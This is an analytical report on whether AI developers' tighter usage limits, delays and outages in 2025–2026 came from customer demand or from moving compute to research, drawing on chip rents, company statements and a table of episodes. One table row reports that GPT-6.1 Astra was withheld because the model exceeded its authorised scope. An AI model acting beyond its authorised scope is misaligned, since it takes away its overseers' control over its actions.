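A dated public promise is the best evidence that something is late. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4.5 said that Plus and Team subscribers would begin to get the model the following week, and Enterprise and Edu subscribers the week after, so anyone could check whether the company kept to those dates. A date in a contract or securities filing is about as good, since a company can face legal trouble if it misleads customers or investors. Unreleased features found in an app's code, and leaked plans like Anthropic's drafts, show that a company was working on something, but seldom when it meant to finish. Phrases such as "coming soon" are almost useless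 because they don't set a date.

A feature may be late for reasons other than scarce compute, since software projects often overrun and safety tests sometimes find problems. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, reports that staff at several leading AI developers feared they had bought too little compute, and that the shortage was forcing companies to choose between products. His example is OpenAI's closure of its video app Sora. Ojha goes further, saying that developers increasingly delay, limit or cancel features that don't fit the compute budget, even when people want them. Ojha's only named example is also Sora, and Ojha says compute was only part of the reason for its closure.

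A compute shortage should first delay features that use a lot of compute per user, such as video or long-running agents. If a developer postponed those but released features that need little compute on time, outsiders would have reason to suspect a lack of chips. If it postponed both kinds, trouble with software or staff would be more likely. Delays limited to compute-heavy features still wouldn't show where the chips went, because the developer may have postponed a video feature to keep compute for its chat customers.

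Outsiders also see a biased sample of delays. They hear about a postponed feature if the developer had announced it or somebody leaked the plan, but not about one that managers quietly cancelled early. If a company became more secretive as it automated its research, visible delays could fall even as the company postponed more features.

A more reliable method is to compare a developer with its own past. Outsiders can record how long the developer takes to extend each new model from its first customers to all paying ones. This took about one to two weeks for GPT-4.5. About two months passed between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, although Fable 5 is a separate model with extra safeguards. If the interval lengthened over several launches of models that carried no unusual danger, a shortage of serving capacity would be a more likely explanation than it is for any single launch.

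## How often does ordinary demand explain a shortage?

For most of 2026, nearly every company selling AI services could blame tighter limits on a general chip shortage. How believable that explanation is depends on how fast demand outgrew supply across the market and on what happened in individual cases.

### Tokens wanted and tokens available

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many tokens Nvidia's newest chips could produce if they only answered requests. It counted 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips at the end of 2025, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, and assumed that they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model. For each kind of request, it calculated how long a rack needs to do the arithmetic and how long it needs to move data in and out of memory, and used the longer time. It then lowered its estimates because chips in 111 benchmark runs reached only about 65%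 of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed.

The growth estimate uses the same two quantities. The world's installed computing power grows 3.4-fold a year and its memory bandwidth 4.1-fold, so computing power sets the limit in the long run. This growth rate is more reliable than the estimate of total capacity because an error that is the same every year doesn't affect it. The total could be badly wrong, since the calculation overestimated benchmark speeds fivefold on average before the correction, and the benchmarks used systems much smaller than a full rack.

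Nobody measures demand directly, so Epoch AI uses two substitutes: the number of tokens Google processes and an estimate for all providers by the newsletter Exponential View. Both grew about tenfold in a year. Falling prices attracted some of the extra use, and Epoch AI says the counts are only a rough guide to how fast demand grows for a model of fixed size at a fixed price.

Even if demand grows much faster than supply, a shortage begins only when spare capacity runs out. Exponential View's total is about 5 billion tokens a second, including the text that models read. If models read eight tokens for each one they write, as Epoch AI assumes for ordinary requests, they were writing about 560 million a second. Nvidia's newest chips could have generated about 20 billion a second for requests of that length, or 35 times as many.

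growth of demand relative to supply: 10 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 2.9 times a year

At that rate, demand would need more than three years to use up the margin.

For long coding sessions, the same chips could generate only about 500 million tokens a second. Epoch AI estimates that about 14 million software engineers use AI every day. If each used as much as the average Meta employee, or as much as Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers use, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The low figure would have left enough spare capacity for another ten months of growth, while the high figure was already eight times capacity.

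A shortage caused by ordinary demand should appear first in coding agents, which have the heaviest users. It did appear there first in 2026, when Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and the coding tool Windsurf all tightened their limits within about a month of one another. This fits the demand explanation, although a developer that wanted chips for research would also start by limiting its heaviest users.

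Epoch AI's supply figure also treats every chip as available to customers, although developers use many for research. If developers gave a growing share of their new chips to research, the capacity left for customers would grow by less than 3.4-fold a year. A gap between demand and total supply can't show how much of the shortage comes from such decisions.

Figures from one developer help a little. *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says that OpenAI's API processed 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion in late March 2026, a rate of growth between six- and ninefold a year. Customers received these tokens, so as a group they got much more service from the API. Some may have switched to smaller models, and customers may have wanted still more service. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial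 officer, said she spent a lot of time looking for last-minute compute and that the company was giving up projects for lack of it.

### What chip rents show

Companies that need more chips quickly have to rent them, so rents measure scarcity independently of what developers tell their customers. In April 2026, a chip from Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation at the time, rented for $4.08 an hour, up 48% from $2.75 two months earlier, according to Hindustan Times, which used data from the rent-tracking company Ornn.

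These are spot prices, which swing widely. Tunguz, an investor who also uses Ornn's data, puts the rent of a B200, one of the Blackwell chips, at $2.31 in early March and $4.95 in late April. If both accounts are right, the price fell in February before it doubled. Tunguz also notes that every major model release since September 2025 coincided with a price jump or came shortly before one. Customers rushing to try a new model would explain this, but developers release models so often that some jumps would fall near a launch by chance.

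Most renters sign contracts for six months or more. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which surveyed more than 100 buyers and sellers, found that the rent of an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By then suppliers had sold all the capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis helps AI developers find chips to rent and sells data on prices, so it benefits from a busy market, but its figures agree with other reports. CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, raised its prices by more than 20% in late 2025 and began asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one.

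Customers' demand for tokens was only one cause of the shortage. SemiAnalysis also describes a supply problem, in which memory became so expensive that server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new installations. Investment in Anthropic, OpenAI and newer AI companies also added to the demand for chips, which those companies use for research as well as for customers. They renewed their contracts for old H100s too, which kept those chips off the market.

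High rents therefore show that chips are scarce, but not who is using them. If a developer moved chips to research and rented replacements, rents would rise just as they would if customers had sent more requests.

### Anthropic in the spring of 2026

Anthropic's customers felt the shortage most. Anthropic's annual run rate, the revenue it would make in a year at its current pace, was $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion in February and $30 billion in April, according to Hindustan Times. The run rate more than tripled in about three and a half months, while the world's capacity to produce tokens, at Epoch AI's rate, grew by a factor of about 1.4. Anthropic had little room to buy a larger share of the world's chips because suppliers had few to sell.

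Outages became frequent in mid-February. Over the 90 days to 8 April, the Claude API was available only 98.95% of the time. David Hsu, who runs the software company Retool, preferred Anthropic's model for his company's agents but switched to OpenAI's because Claude kept failing.

On 13 March Anthropic temporarily doubled its usage limits outside peak hours. On 26 March, two days before that offer ended, Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar announced on X that free users and subscribers would reach their five-hour limits sooner between 5 am and 11 am Pacific time on weekdays. He attributed the change to growing demand. TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026) reports his estimate that about 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan were most affected. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that only about 2% of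 those on the largest plan would notice a difference.

The timing of these two changes is evidence against a large diversion to research. Anthropic was short of chips in the morning, when Americans and Europeans are both at work, but had enough left over at other times to give some away. A developer that badly wanted more research compute would have had a use for those spare chips. The evidence is modest, because the offer lasted only two weeks and Anthropic may have meant it to encourage customers to work at other hours.

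In May, Anthropic leased Colossus 1, which gave it over 300 megawatts of capacity and more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. At the same time, it announced that it was doubling Claude Code's five-hour limits for Pro, Max and Team plans and some business customers, ending the peak-hour reduction for Claude Code on Pro and Max, and raising API limits for its Opus models. If each chip counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, the leased chips equal 13% to 26% of Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. If customers had been using about a third of that fleet and had received all the new capacity, their compute would have grown by 40% to 75%. The real increase was probably smaller, since the fleet had grown by May.

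Limits that ease when new chips arrive are evidence that ordinary demand caused the shortage. If Anthropic had taken chips from customers because they were worth more in research, it would have had the same reason to give the new chips to research, and the limits would have stayed. Instead, it used the new chips to give customers more capacity. The changes also undid the March limits, as one would expect if those had been a stopgap.

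This doesn't prove that demand caused the shortage. Colossus 1 may have been poorly suited to large training runs, in which case its chips would have gone to customers whatever caused the limits. Chips are also interchangeable enough that Anthropic could have served customers from Colossus 1 and moved some of its older serving chips to research. And a company has an obvious reason to announce higher limits on the day it announces a large purchase.

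The old limits also weren't quite as unavoidable as they had seemed. The higher limits in the announcement took effect at once, but Anthropic expected to get the new capacity "within the month". For some days or weeks it must have met the extra use with chips it already had, by running closer to full capacity or by borrowing chips from other work.

Anthropic's accounts also support this. If Anthropic had spent the same share of its compute budget on serving paying customers as it did a year earlier, it would have spent about $3.9 billion on them in the first half of 2026 instead of $2.4 billion, or 65% more. That might well have made the peak-hour limits unnecessary. Rapid growth in demand created the shortage, but Anthropic decided how much of it would fall on customers.

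### Copilot and Gemini

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, rationed its coding assistant Copilot in the same weeks. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports that GitHub announced new limits on 10 April, citing rapid growth and intensive use. On 20 April GitHub (2026) stopped accepting new subscribers to its Student, Pro and Pro+ plans and tightened the limits again. It said that agents working for long periods, often several at once, used far more resources than the plans were meant to provide. It gradually reopened sign-ups from 17 June, according to GitHub's *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026).

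GitHub Copilot mostly runs models that other companies developed, and GitHub has no large research programme competing for chips. Copilot customers still faced the kind of rationing that outsiders might take as a sign of computing power moving to research if it happened at Anthropic or OpenAI. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft, which owns GitHub, develops its own models.

GitHub may have frozen Copilot sign-ups more because it was losing money on the service than because it lacked chips. The Next Web's *GitHub freezes new Copilot sign-ups* quotes GitHub's vice-president of product, Joe Binder, as saying that a handful of requests now commonly cost more than a subscriber pays for the month. GitHub also kept Copilot Free open to new users while it closed the paid plans. That fits a company losing money on heavy subscribers, since one that only lacked chips would sooner turn away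 people who pay nothing. Other coding tools changed their pricing at about the same time. The Decoder reports that OpenAI began charging businesses for its coding agent Codex by the token instead of by the message, and that Windsurf replaced its credits with daily and weekly quotas.

Google's rationing is harder to explain by cost, because it affected a large customer that presumably paid for its use. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Google limited Meta's use of its Gemini models because it couldn't supply as much computing capacity as Meta wanted. Google also restricted other clients, though Meta was among the worst affected. Meta told its staff to use tokens more efficiently and moved some work to its own model, Muse Spark.

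Both companies declined to comment, so the ordinary-demand explanation rests on unnamed sources, though Google's agreement to pay SpaceX for computing capacity supports it. But Google also develops frontier models and competes with Meta, so it would make sense for Google to give Meta's work the lowest priority whether customers or Google's own researchers wanted the chips.

### The market at the end of 2026

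The shortage lasted through the year. Tunguz (2026) quotes Sundar Pichai saying on Alphabet's second-quarter earnings call that Google was still short of supply, and Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, saying that Amazon would not meet all its demand in 2026 or, he believed, in 2027. Sales at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48% in the quarter to September. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off* says that a lack of computing power had held Azure back for years and that some capacity Microsoft rented from other companies had arrived late. Supply was growing too. Microsoft opened 24 data centres in that quarter, and Google's cloud revenue doubled from a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026).

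Rents stayed high, but estimates of how high differ. In October the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz used Ornn's data to show that H200 rents had risen 160% since January, B200 rents 120% and H100 rents 35%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which follows the prices that 75 providers advertise, shows the median for the newest group of chips rising from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the oldest group became 40% cheaper. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts a B200 at $9.52 an hour in the last week of November, but it doesn't name its index. That is far above the other figures, so the direction of rents is more reliable than their level.

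Small buyers faced delays as well as higher prices. Indian AI companies that could afford chips were waiting three or four months for them in November, according to Rediff's *GPU Shortage Puts India's AI Startups In A Bind* (2026).

Developers began to explain tighter limits by cost as well as demand. xAI cut the allowances of Grok Bot, an agent it had launched in August. Elon Musk said the cost of serving it had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were ‘unsustainably high’*. According to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Says Grok Bot Costs Are Unsustainably High*, a separate fault had made the usage display read too high, so the cut looked larger to some users than it was.

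OpenAI merged the ChatGPT and Codex allowances and changed how it counted GPT-6.2 use, so subscribers could run out up to 40% faster. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reports that an OpenAI employee, Thibault Sottiaux, called the earlier calculation a "billing mistake". Someone whose allowance runs out 40% faster gets about 29% less work from it.

A company that cuts service to save money may still be moving computing power to research. When it stops serving unprofitable requests, it frees chips, but it rarely says how it uses them. xAI could give them to other customers or to its researchers. Its owner, SpaceX, also rents chips to other AI developers and could rent these out too.

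Google gave no immediate explanation when subscribers to its AI Ultra plans found smaller allowances on 1 December. One user's records showed a fall from about 2,200 units a week to 1,300, or 41%, according to TechRadar's *‘It is unacceptable’*. Google had ended introductory discounts on two of its new models the day before. That timing makes the cut look more like a pricing decision than a response to a sudden surge in demand, but subscribers objected that a discount on the models shouldn't affect a flat monthly fee.

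### Counting the episodes

The table lists 15 episodes from 2025 and 2026 in which customers got less service than before, or less than they expected. The last column gives the best-supported cause of each. The table leaves out single outages, which are too frequent to list, and OpenAI's closure of Sora, which reportedly freed chips for other products. The August case comes from The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026), a post on a campaigning blog.

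| Date | What customers saw | Stated cause | Independent support | What followed | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 for top subscribers first | Too little compute | High price suggests a costly model | Other paying users got it within about two weeks | Demand |
| April–July 2025 | GPT-4.5 leaves the API | "To prioritize building future models" | Replacement was far cheaper to use | ChatGPT kept the model until August | Diversion |
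| August–September 2025 | Claude's answers get worse | Infrastructure bugs | Symptoms don't fit a shortage | Anthropic published a post-mortem | Fault |
| March 2026 | Claude's limits tighter at peak hours | Growing demand | Outages and high rents at the time | Claude Code's peak-hour cut ended in May | Demand |
| March 2026 | Windsurf introduces quotas | Unclear | General shortage | Extra use sold at API prices | Unknown |
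| March–April 2026 | Claude Code gets worse | A bug and two product changes | User's logs show a decline, not its cause | Anthropic reversed all three | Fault |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos for selected organisations only | Danger of misuse | Vetted users came first, but leaked drafts also mention cost | Public model of the same class in June | Safety |
| April 2026 | Copilot limits and sign-up pause | Heavy use by agents | General shortage | Sign-ups reopened from June | Demand |
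| June 2026 | Google caps Meta's use of Gemini | No comment; press sources blame capacity | Google was buying outside capacity | Meta moved work to its own model | Demand |
| August 2026 | Five-hour cap returns for ChatGPT Plus | Unclear | None | OpenAI merged allowances later in the year | Unknown |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra for selected customers first | Hacking ability | OpenAI restricted it internally too | Wider release planned within days | Safety |
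| October 2026 | No public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Model exceeded its authorised scope | None beyond press reports | GPT-6.2 in November | Safety |
| Late 2026 | Grok Bot allowances cut | Cost of serving | Other agents also cost more than subscribers pay | No resets or new prices announced | Cost |
| Late 2026 | ChatGPT allowance runs out faster | "Billing mistake" | None | Some users moved to rivals | Cost |
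| December 2026 | Google AI Ultra allowances shrink | None at first | One user's records | Users complained and rationed the larger models | Unknown |

Demand accounts for four of the 15 episodes, safety for three, faults for two, cost for two and diversion for one. The causes of the other three are unknown. If all three had the same cause, they could raise demand's total to seven, a little under half, or diversion's to four. Some of the labels are debatable, since GitHub's pause could count as cost and the evidence about Google's cap depends on unnamed sources.

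In seven of the 12 episodes with a known cause, the best explanation was a safety decision, a fault or cost, so many episodes may not involve a shortage of chips. Of the five episodes that a lack of chips does explain, four came from demand. Even if those five were a random sample of all shortages, the 95% confidence interval for the proportion caused by diversion would run from below 1% to about 72%.

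The 15 episodes are not a random sample. They come from company notices, press reports and users' complaints, which favour famous products and changes that annoyed many people. Chu and colleagues and the researchers at Microsoft collected outages systematically, but their data don't cover rate limits, waitlists or retired models. A developer that quietly used its new chips for research would appear in none of these sources unless its customers noticed.

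Most of the causes are also self-reported, and companies prefer some explanations to others. Pichai called Google's shortage "a sign of momentum & rapid adoption". Telling customers that their chips were going to research could help a developer's rivals and displease its investors, so the count probably understates diversion. In a general shortage, a developer could also divert some chips and truthfully blame demand for the limits that followed, and the episode would be counted as demand.

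## When have developers moved computing power between customers and research?

In a few cases, executives, employees or leaked memos have described where a company's chips went. These accounts can settle whether computing power moved between customers and research, which rate limits and outages can't do. But they come mostly from companies whose staff talk to journalists or investors, so they are not a representative sample.

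| When | Where the chips went | Who says so | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google: from small research projects to a large training run | Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher | Nothing |
| February 2025 | DeepSeek: from customers to research at night, and back by day | DeepSeek | Lower prices at night |
| August 2025 | OpenAI: to ChatGPT subscribers first and new API customers last | Sam Altman | Higher limits for subscribers |
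| July–December 2025 | Microsoft: new chips to its own products and research before its cloud clients | Amy Hood, chief financial officer | Cloud growth just under 40% |
| March 2026 | OpenAI: from Sora to coding and business products | Press reports and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | The closure of Sora |
| By May 2026 | Google: from its own researchers to paying customers | Current and former employees | Researchers leaving |

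The March 2026 OpenAI case is the only one in the table in which customers lost a service they were using. The table leaves out GPT-4.5's removal from the API, which OpenAI linked to building future models without saying how many chips it freed.

### The closure of Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would shut down Sora's app, website and API. A spokesperson told reporters that the Sora research team would continue to work on simulating the physical world, for use in robotics, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* reported that the company said it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs.

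Most of the chips freed by closing Sora seem to have gone to other customers. Jin and Toonkel (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* that OpenAI was weeks from finishing a model code-named Spud and needed chips for the coding and business products that would run on it. Parekh's *AI* quotes a press account of a memo in which Altman told staff that closing Sora would free computing resources to run Spud. Heath (2026), who visited OpenAI's headquarters that week, named the same beneficiaries in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*.

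Some chips may still have reached researchers. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kantrowitz that a newly pre-trained model like Spud goes on to reinforcement learning, where it practises solving problems. That stage is training, but it also needs a lot of inference, so "running Spud" could cover both. *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (Jacobs, 2026) cites a person familiar with the company's discussions who said Sora's growing demands had left other research teams with less capacity. Those teams would have wanted a share of the chips.

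OpenAI also gave up some research. The Sora team was about to train a new video model for ChatGPT, but OpenAI cancelled the run after working out the cost, according to Jin and Toonkel. The company therefore cut a product and a research project at the same time, and if the reports are right, products built on Spud gained from both.

The number of chips was probably small. Jin and Toonkel's source said Sora was losing about $1 million a day. If the whole loss were rent for chips at $2 an hour:

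$1,000,000 ÷ ($2 × 24 hours) ≈ 21,000 chips

That is a little over 1% of Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The true number could be higher, because Sora's revenue covered part of its costs, or lower, because the loss also included salaries and other expenses. If all of these chips had gone to research, OpenAI's research compute would have grown by only about 2%.

The two priorities Brockman gave in the interview with Kantrowitz were both products, a personal assistant and an agent that solves hard problems. He said OpenAI would not have enough compute even for those two, and he attributed the shortage to demand. An outsider could easily have misread the closure as a sign that OpenAI was starting to move compute from customers to automated research. The product used a lot of chips and ended suddenly, and in the same interview Brockman said OpenAI was in the early phase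 of a "takeoff", partly because AI was speeding up its own development. He also discussed an automated AI researcher that the company was building.

OpenAI also had other reasons to cut Sora. Its users had fallen from a peak of about a million to fewer than 500,000, and a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times says OpenAI closed it only "in part" to free compute. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, had already told employees in a memo to avoid "distracting side quests", according to Futurism's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down*.

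Customers and partners had almost no warning. OpenAI published a post about Sora's safety the day before it announced that it was closing Sora. Many executives at Disney, which had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, learned of the decision less than an hour before the public did. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that OpenAI had moved Sora's chips to Spud before the announcement. OpenAI's researchers can see how chips are divided between teams on an internal dashboard, so they could have seen the change before Disney learned of the decision.

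OpenAI may bring Sora back, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. A revival would fit better with a temporary pause of a costly product while chips were short than with a lasting decision to spend those chips on research. OpenAI might also have changed its mind about the market for video, since Google and xAI had continued to develop their video products.

### New chips at Microsoft

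On Microsoft's earnings call of 28 January 2026, chief financial officer Amy Hood described how the company allocates new chips when demand exceeds supply. She said they go first to Microsoft's own AI products, such as M365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, then to research and product development, and that the cloud business, Azure, gets "the remainder". Because this allocation covers only new chips, no customer had to lose existing capacity.

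Hood also estimated the effect on Azure, whose revenue grew 39% in the quarter to December 2025, or 38% without exchange-rate effects. She said growth would have been "over 40" if Azure had received all the GPUs that came online in that quarter and the one before. Growth of exactly 40% would have made Azure's revenue about 1% higher. She didn't say how far over 40, so this is a lower limit on the revenue Azure gave up.

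Hood's statement is weak evidence that Microsoft diverted computing power to research. Copilot users are customers too, and their needs came before those of Microsoft's researchers. Hood didn't say how many chips each group received. Some capacity also moved the other way, because Microsoft had used its chips more efficiently and reassigned part of the freed capacity to Azure during the quarter.

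Azure's customers include AI developers such as OpenAI, which can use the chips it rents for its own research. OpenAI accounts for about 45% of the commercial revenue that Microsoft has under contract but has not yet recorded. When Microsoft gives a chip to its own researchers instead of Azure, it may therefore be moving that chip from one company's research to another's.

Investors saw only slower growth, and Microsoft's shares fell more than 5% after the results, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft’s stock declines after Azure cloud growth dips below 40%* (2026). Hood explained the allocation when an analyst asked whether Microsoft's spending on data centres was paying off. She had a motive to present slower growth as a choice, because the alternative explanation was weak demand. But she was making a formal statement to investors, so the order of priorities she gave is probably accurate.

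High priority did not guarantee enough chips or a profitable service. GitHub Copilot was in the first group, but GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers to its paid individual plans less than three months later.

### Google's researchers

Google researchers sometimes feel that they lose out to paying customers for computing power, according to current and former employees quoted in *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times. The employees described compute as a precious resource that goes mostly to high-priority projects. Google's search and cloud businesses also compete for its TPUs, the chips it designs itself.

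Dai, the former researcher, wanted to improve how Google's Gemini models understand images after one of them couldn't tell from photographs who was winning a board game. He decided he wouldn't get enough compute for this at Google and left to found a company.

Google replied that it has a rigorous process for balancing customers' needs with long-term research. Pichai has said that the company's leaders make sure Google DeepMind has the compute it needs to build the best models. These statements don't contradict the employees' account, because Google could protect the work on its main models while researchers with other interests lack compute.

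Much of the reported competition for computing power is between research projects. According to Dai, a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and some people abandoned their work. Google still has a pool of computing power for individual researchers, but the pool shrinks whenever the company trains a large model. When researchers lose chips, the chips may therefore have gone to other research rather than to customers.

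Most of the people quoted by name had left Google, several to found companies, so they have some reason to stress how hard it was to get compute there. Nobody said how many chips had moved. Anna Goldie, another founder, said Google offered her more compute to persuade her to stay, so it evidently had some to give to researchers it badly wanted to keep.

Google's customers were short of compute at about the same time. The report that Google had capped Meta's use of Gemini appeared in June. Outsiders who heard only from the researchers, or only from Meta, might have concluded that Google was moving chips to the other side. Complaints from both sides suggest that Google had too few chips for everyone, but they don't show which side lost more.

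### OpenAI's priorities after GPT-5

In August 2025 Altman publicly ranked the claims on OpenAI's compute. GPT-5 had just launched, and he warned of a major capacity crunch in the following week, according to The Decoder (2025). On 12 August he set out this order, which The Stack reported:

1. Paying ChatGPT users would get more total use than they had before GPT-5.
2. OpenAI would meet API demand up to the capacity it had already allocated and promised to customers, which left room for about 30% growth.
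3. It would improve the free version of ChatGPT.
4. It would then serve new API demand.

Altman's list does not include research. He may have omitted it because he was addressing customers, or because research had a separate budget that he did not plan to change. The list therefore can't show whether research lost chips.

In those weeks, OpenAI doubled limits for Plus and Team subscribers for a weekend and later raised paying users' limits on reasoning models, which use more compute, according to Platformer. It must have found the capacity within days. It could have taken chips from research, but it also had ways to free up capacity without doing so. For example, it planned to switch users who reached their limits to smaller versions of GPT-5 until the limits reset.

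New chips could also have covered much of the increase. Altman said OpenAI's fleet would roughly double over the next five months, which is equivalent to growth of about 5.3 times a year:

2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3

Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 imply growth of 4.5 times, so his claim is plausible. At the rate he gave, the fleet grows by about 15% a month, so OpenAI could have given customers much more compute within a month or two without taking any from its researchers. The share of its compute used to serve customers rose from about a quarter to about a half over 2025, but annual figures can't show how much of that rise came after GPT-5's launch.

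Altman also put improvements for free users ahead of new API customers, which outsiders might not expect in a shortage. A company that wanted to start using GPT-5 through the API might have had to wait while free users got better service. An outsider watching only ChatGPT's free limits would have missed that shortage.

### Days and nights at DeepSeek

DeepSeek moves chips between customers and research every day, according to the company's own account, reproduced in DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025). At night, when fewer requests arrive, it switches some servers from answering customers to research and training. In the 24 hours to noon Beijing time on 28 February 2025, its V3 and R1 models ran on 278 servers at the busiest time and 226.75 on average, with eight Nvidia H800 chips in each server.

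Averaged over the day, about 51 of the 278 servers, or 410 chips, were therefore free for other work. That is 18% of the peak. DeepSeek didn't publish the number of servers it used at night, but the average gives a rough idea. If all 278 had served customers for 16 hours, the average over the other eight hours would have been:

(226.75 × 24 − 278 × 16) ÷ 8 ≈ 124 servers

More than half of the pool would then have been available for research at night. Customers had priority during the day. According to the copy of DeepSeek's text in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, "all nodes" ran inference at peak hours, presumably meaning all the servers in this shared pool.

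The accounts show why DeepSeek would give customers priority by day. At $2 per chip-hour, the servers cost $87,072 for the day. If DeepSeek had charged R1's prices for every token, it would have earned $562,027, or about $6.50 for each dollar of chips, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). Its real revenue was lower because V3 is cheaper, the app and website are free, and it offers night discounts. Still, a chip serving paying customers by day may earn several times its cost. If no requests came in at night, the chip would earn nothing, so DeepSeek could use it for research without losing sales.

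DeepSeek's figures cover one day at one company, and outsiders cannot check them. In 2025, Anthropic switched some Amazon chips to training in the evenings, which suggests that such switching is not unusual.

This routine could involve far more chips than the visible cases. Suppose a developer as large as OpenAI at the end of 2025 used half its chips to serve customers at peak, and released the same fraction of those chips as DeepSeek did. Research would gain about 160,000 H100-equivalents on average over the day, more than seven times what the closure of Sora may have freed, and customers would lose nothing. A service with customers in many time zones would probably have fewer chips to release, because its demand varies less over the day.

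The night discount is one of the few signs that outsiders could follow. A developer that lowers its prices at night wants more customers then, even though serving them uses chips that could have gone to research. If it ended the discount while night-time demand was still low, research might have become the more valuable use of those chips. It could also end the discount because night-time demand had grown. Outsiders could track Anthropic's March 2026 offer of doubled limits outside peak hours in the same way.

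### Are research budgets fixed in advance?

DeepSeek's daily movement of compute might not represent how most compute is divided. A sceptic could argue that developers set research budgets months ahead, because large training runs need thousands of chips for weeks and research teams plan around them. When customers want more than the serving budget allows, developers would buy more chips or limit customers' usage rather than take compute from research. Tighter limits would then be almost no evidence of how much compute research is using.

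Several statements support this view. Hood said Microsoft makes "long-term decisions" when it allocates GPUs. Altman referred to the API's "currently allocated capacity", which suggests each service had a quota. Pichai's remark about DeepMind suggests that Google protects computing power for its most important research even when customers are waiting.

Other evidence suggests budgets are less rigid. The 2024 pause showed that Google researchers can't always count on the compute the company has promised them. OpenAI reassigned Sora's chips even though its video team had a training run ready to start. Brockman said the "pain" of deciding how to allocate compute inside OpenAI was increasing, which would be odd if budgets already determined the allocation.

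Both views could be true if a developer protects most of its research compute for a quarter at a time and moves a smaller part from hour to hour. On the evidence so far, the hourly shifts mostly use chips that customers don't need at the time. Larger shifts seem to happen when managers decide who will get new chips, as Microsoft did, or when they close a product.

If that is right, a developer automating its research would probably begin by assigning more of its next data centre to research, without taking chips away from existing customers.

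### Training pauses as a test

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in August and September 2026 for safety reasons. Such a pause is close to an experiment because it frees research chips for reasons unrelated to customer demand. If usage limits loosened or answers became faster during the pause, and the improvement ended when training resumed, outsiders would have good evidence that chips can move from research to customers within weeks. It would also suggest that research had been using chips that customers wanted.

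The effect of a pause on customers depends on how much compute it frees. If customers normally use half of a developer's compute, and the developer pauses training that used another 10% and gives all of that to customers, serving capacity would rise by 20%. At the growth rates in the earlier worked example, demand outgrows supply by about 4% in two weeks, so customers would still notice the improvement.

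If the paused training had used only 2% of the fleet, serving capacity would have risen by 4%, and two weeks of ordinary growth would have canceled the gain. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending, which would be about 5% of all its compute if research gets half. A single run can use much more than that while in progress, but a pause might affect only some runs.

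If customers saw no improvement during a pause, outsiders would learn little, because the developer might have given the chips to other research. OpenAI did this in August with most of the chips it had taken from its Astra models. A developer with a long queue of experiments would probably use a pause to run them, and its customers would see no change even if it had been moving chips from them to research for months.

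A null result could also have more mundane causes. The paused chips may have stood idle because engineers expected to restart training soon. Some may have been in data centres poorly placed to serve customers. Managers may not have wanted to raise limits for two weeks and then lower them again, since subscribers resent a cut more than they value a brief increase. In that case speed could improve while limits stayed the same, so a test should measure both.

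Other events in those months would make the result harder to interpret. Both companies launched new models in September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which could have changed demand and the compute used for each answer. OpenAI also brought back a five-hour cap for ChatGPT Plus in August. If the cap returned during a pause, that would be weak evidence against the idea that subscribers received the freed chips, but OpenAI's reason for the cap is unclear.

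A careful test would send the same prompts through the API to an older model that the developer didn't change, from several weeks before the pause to several weeks after it. It would compare quiet hours with quiet hours and use models from companies that didn't pause as a control. OpenAI and Anthropic can't serve as controls for each other because both paused training in the same two months.

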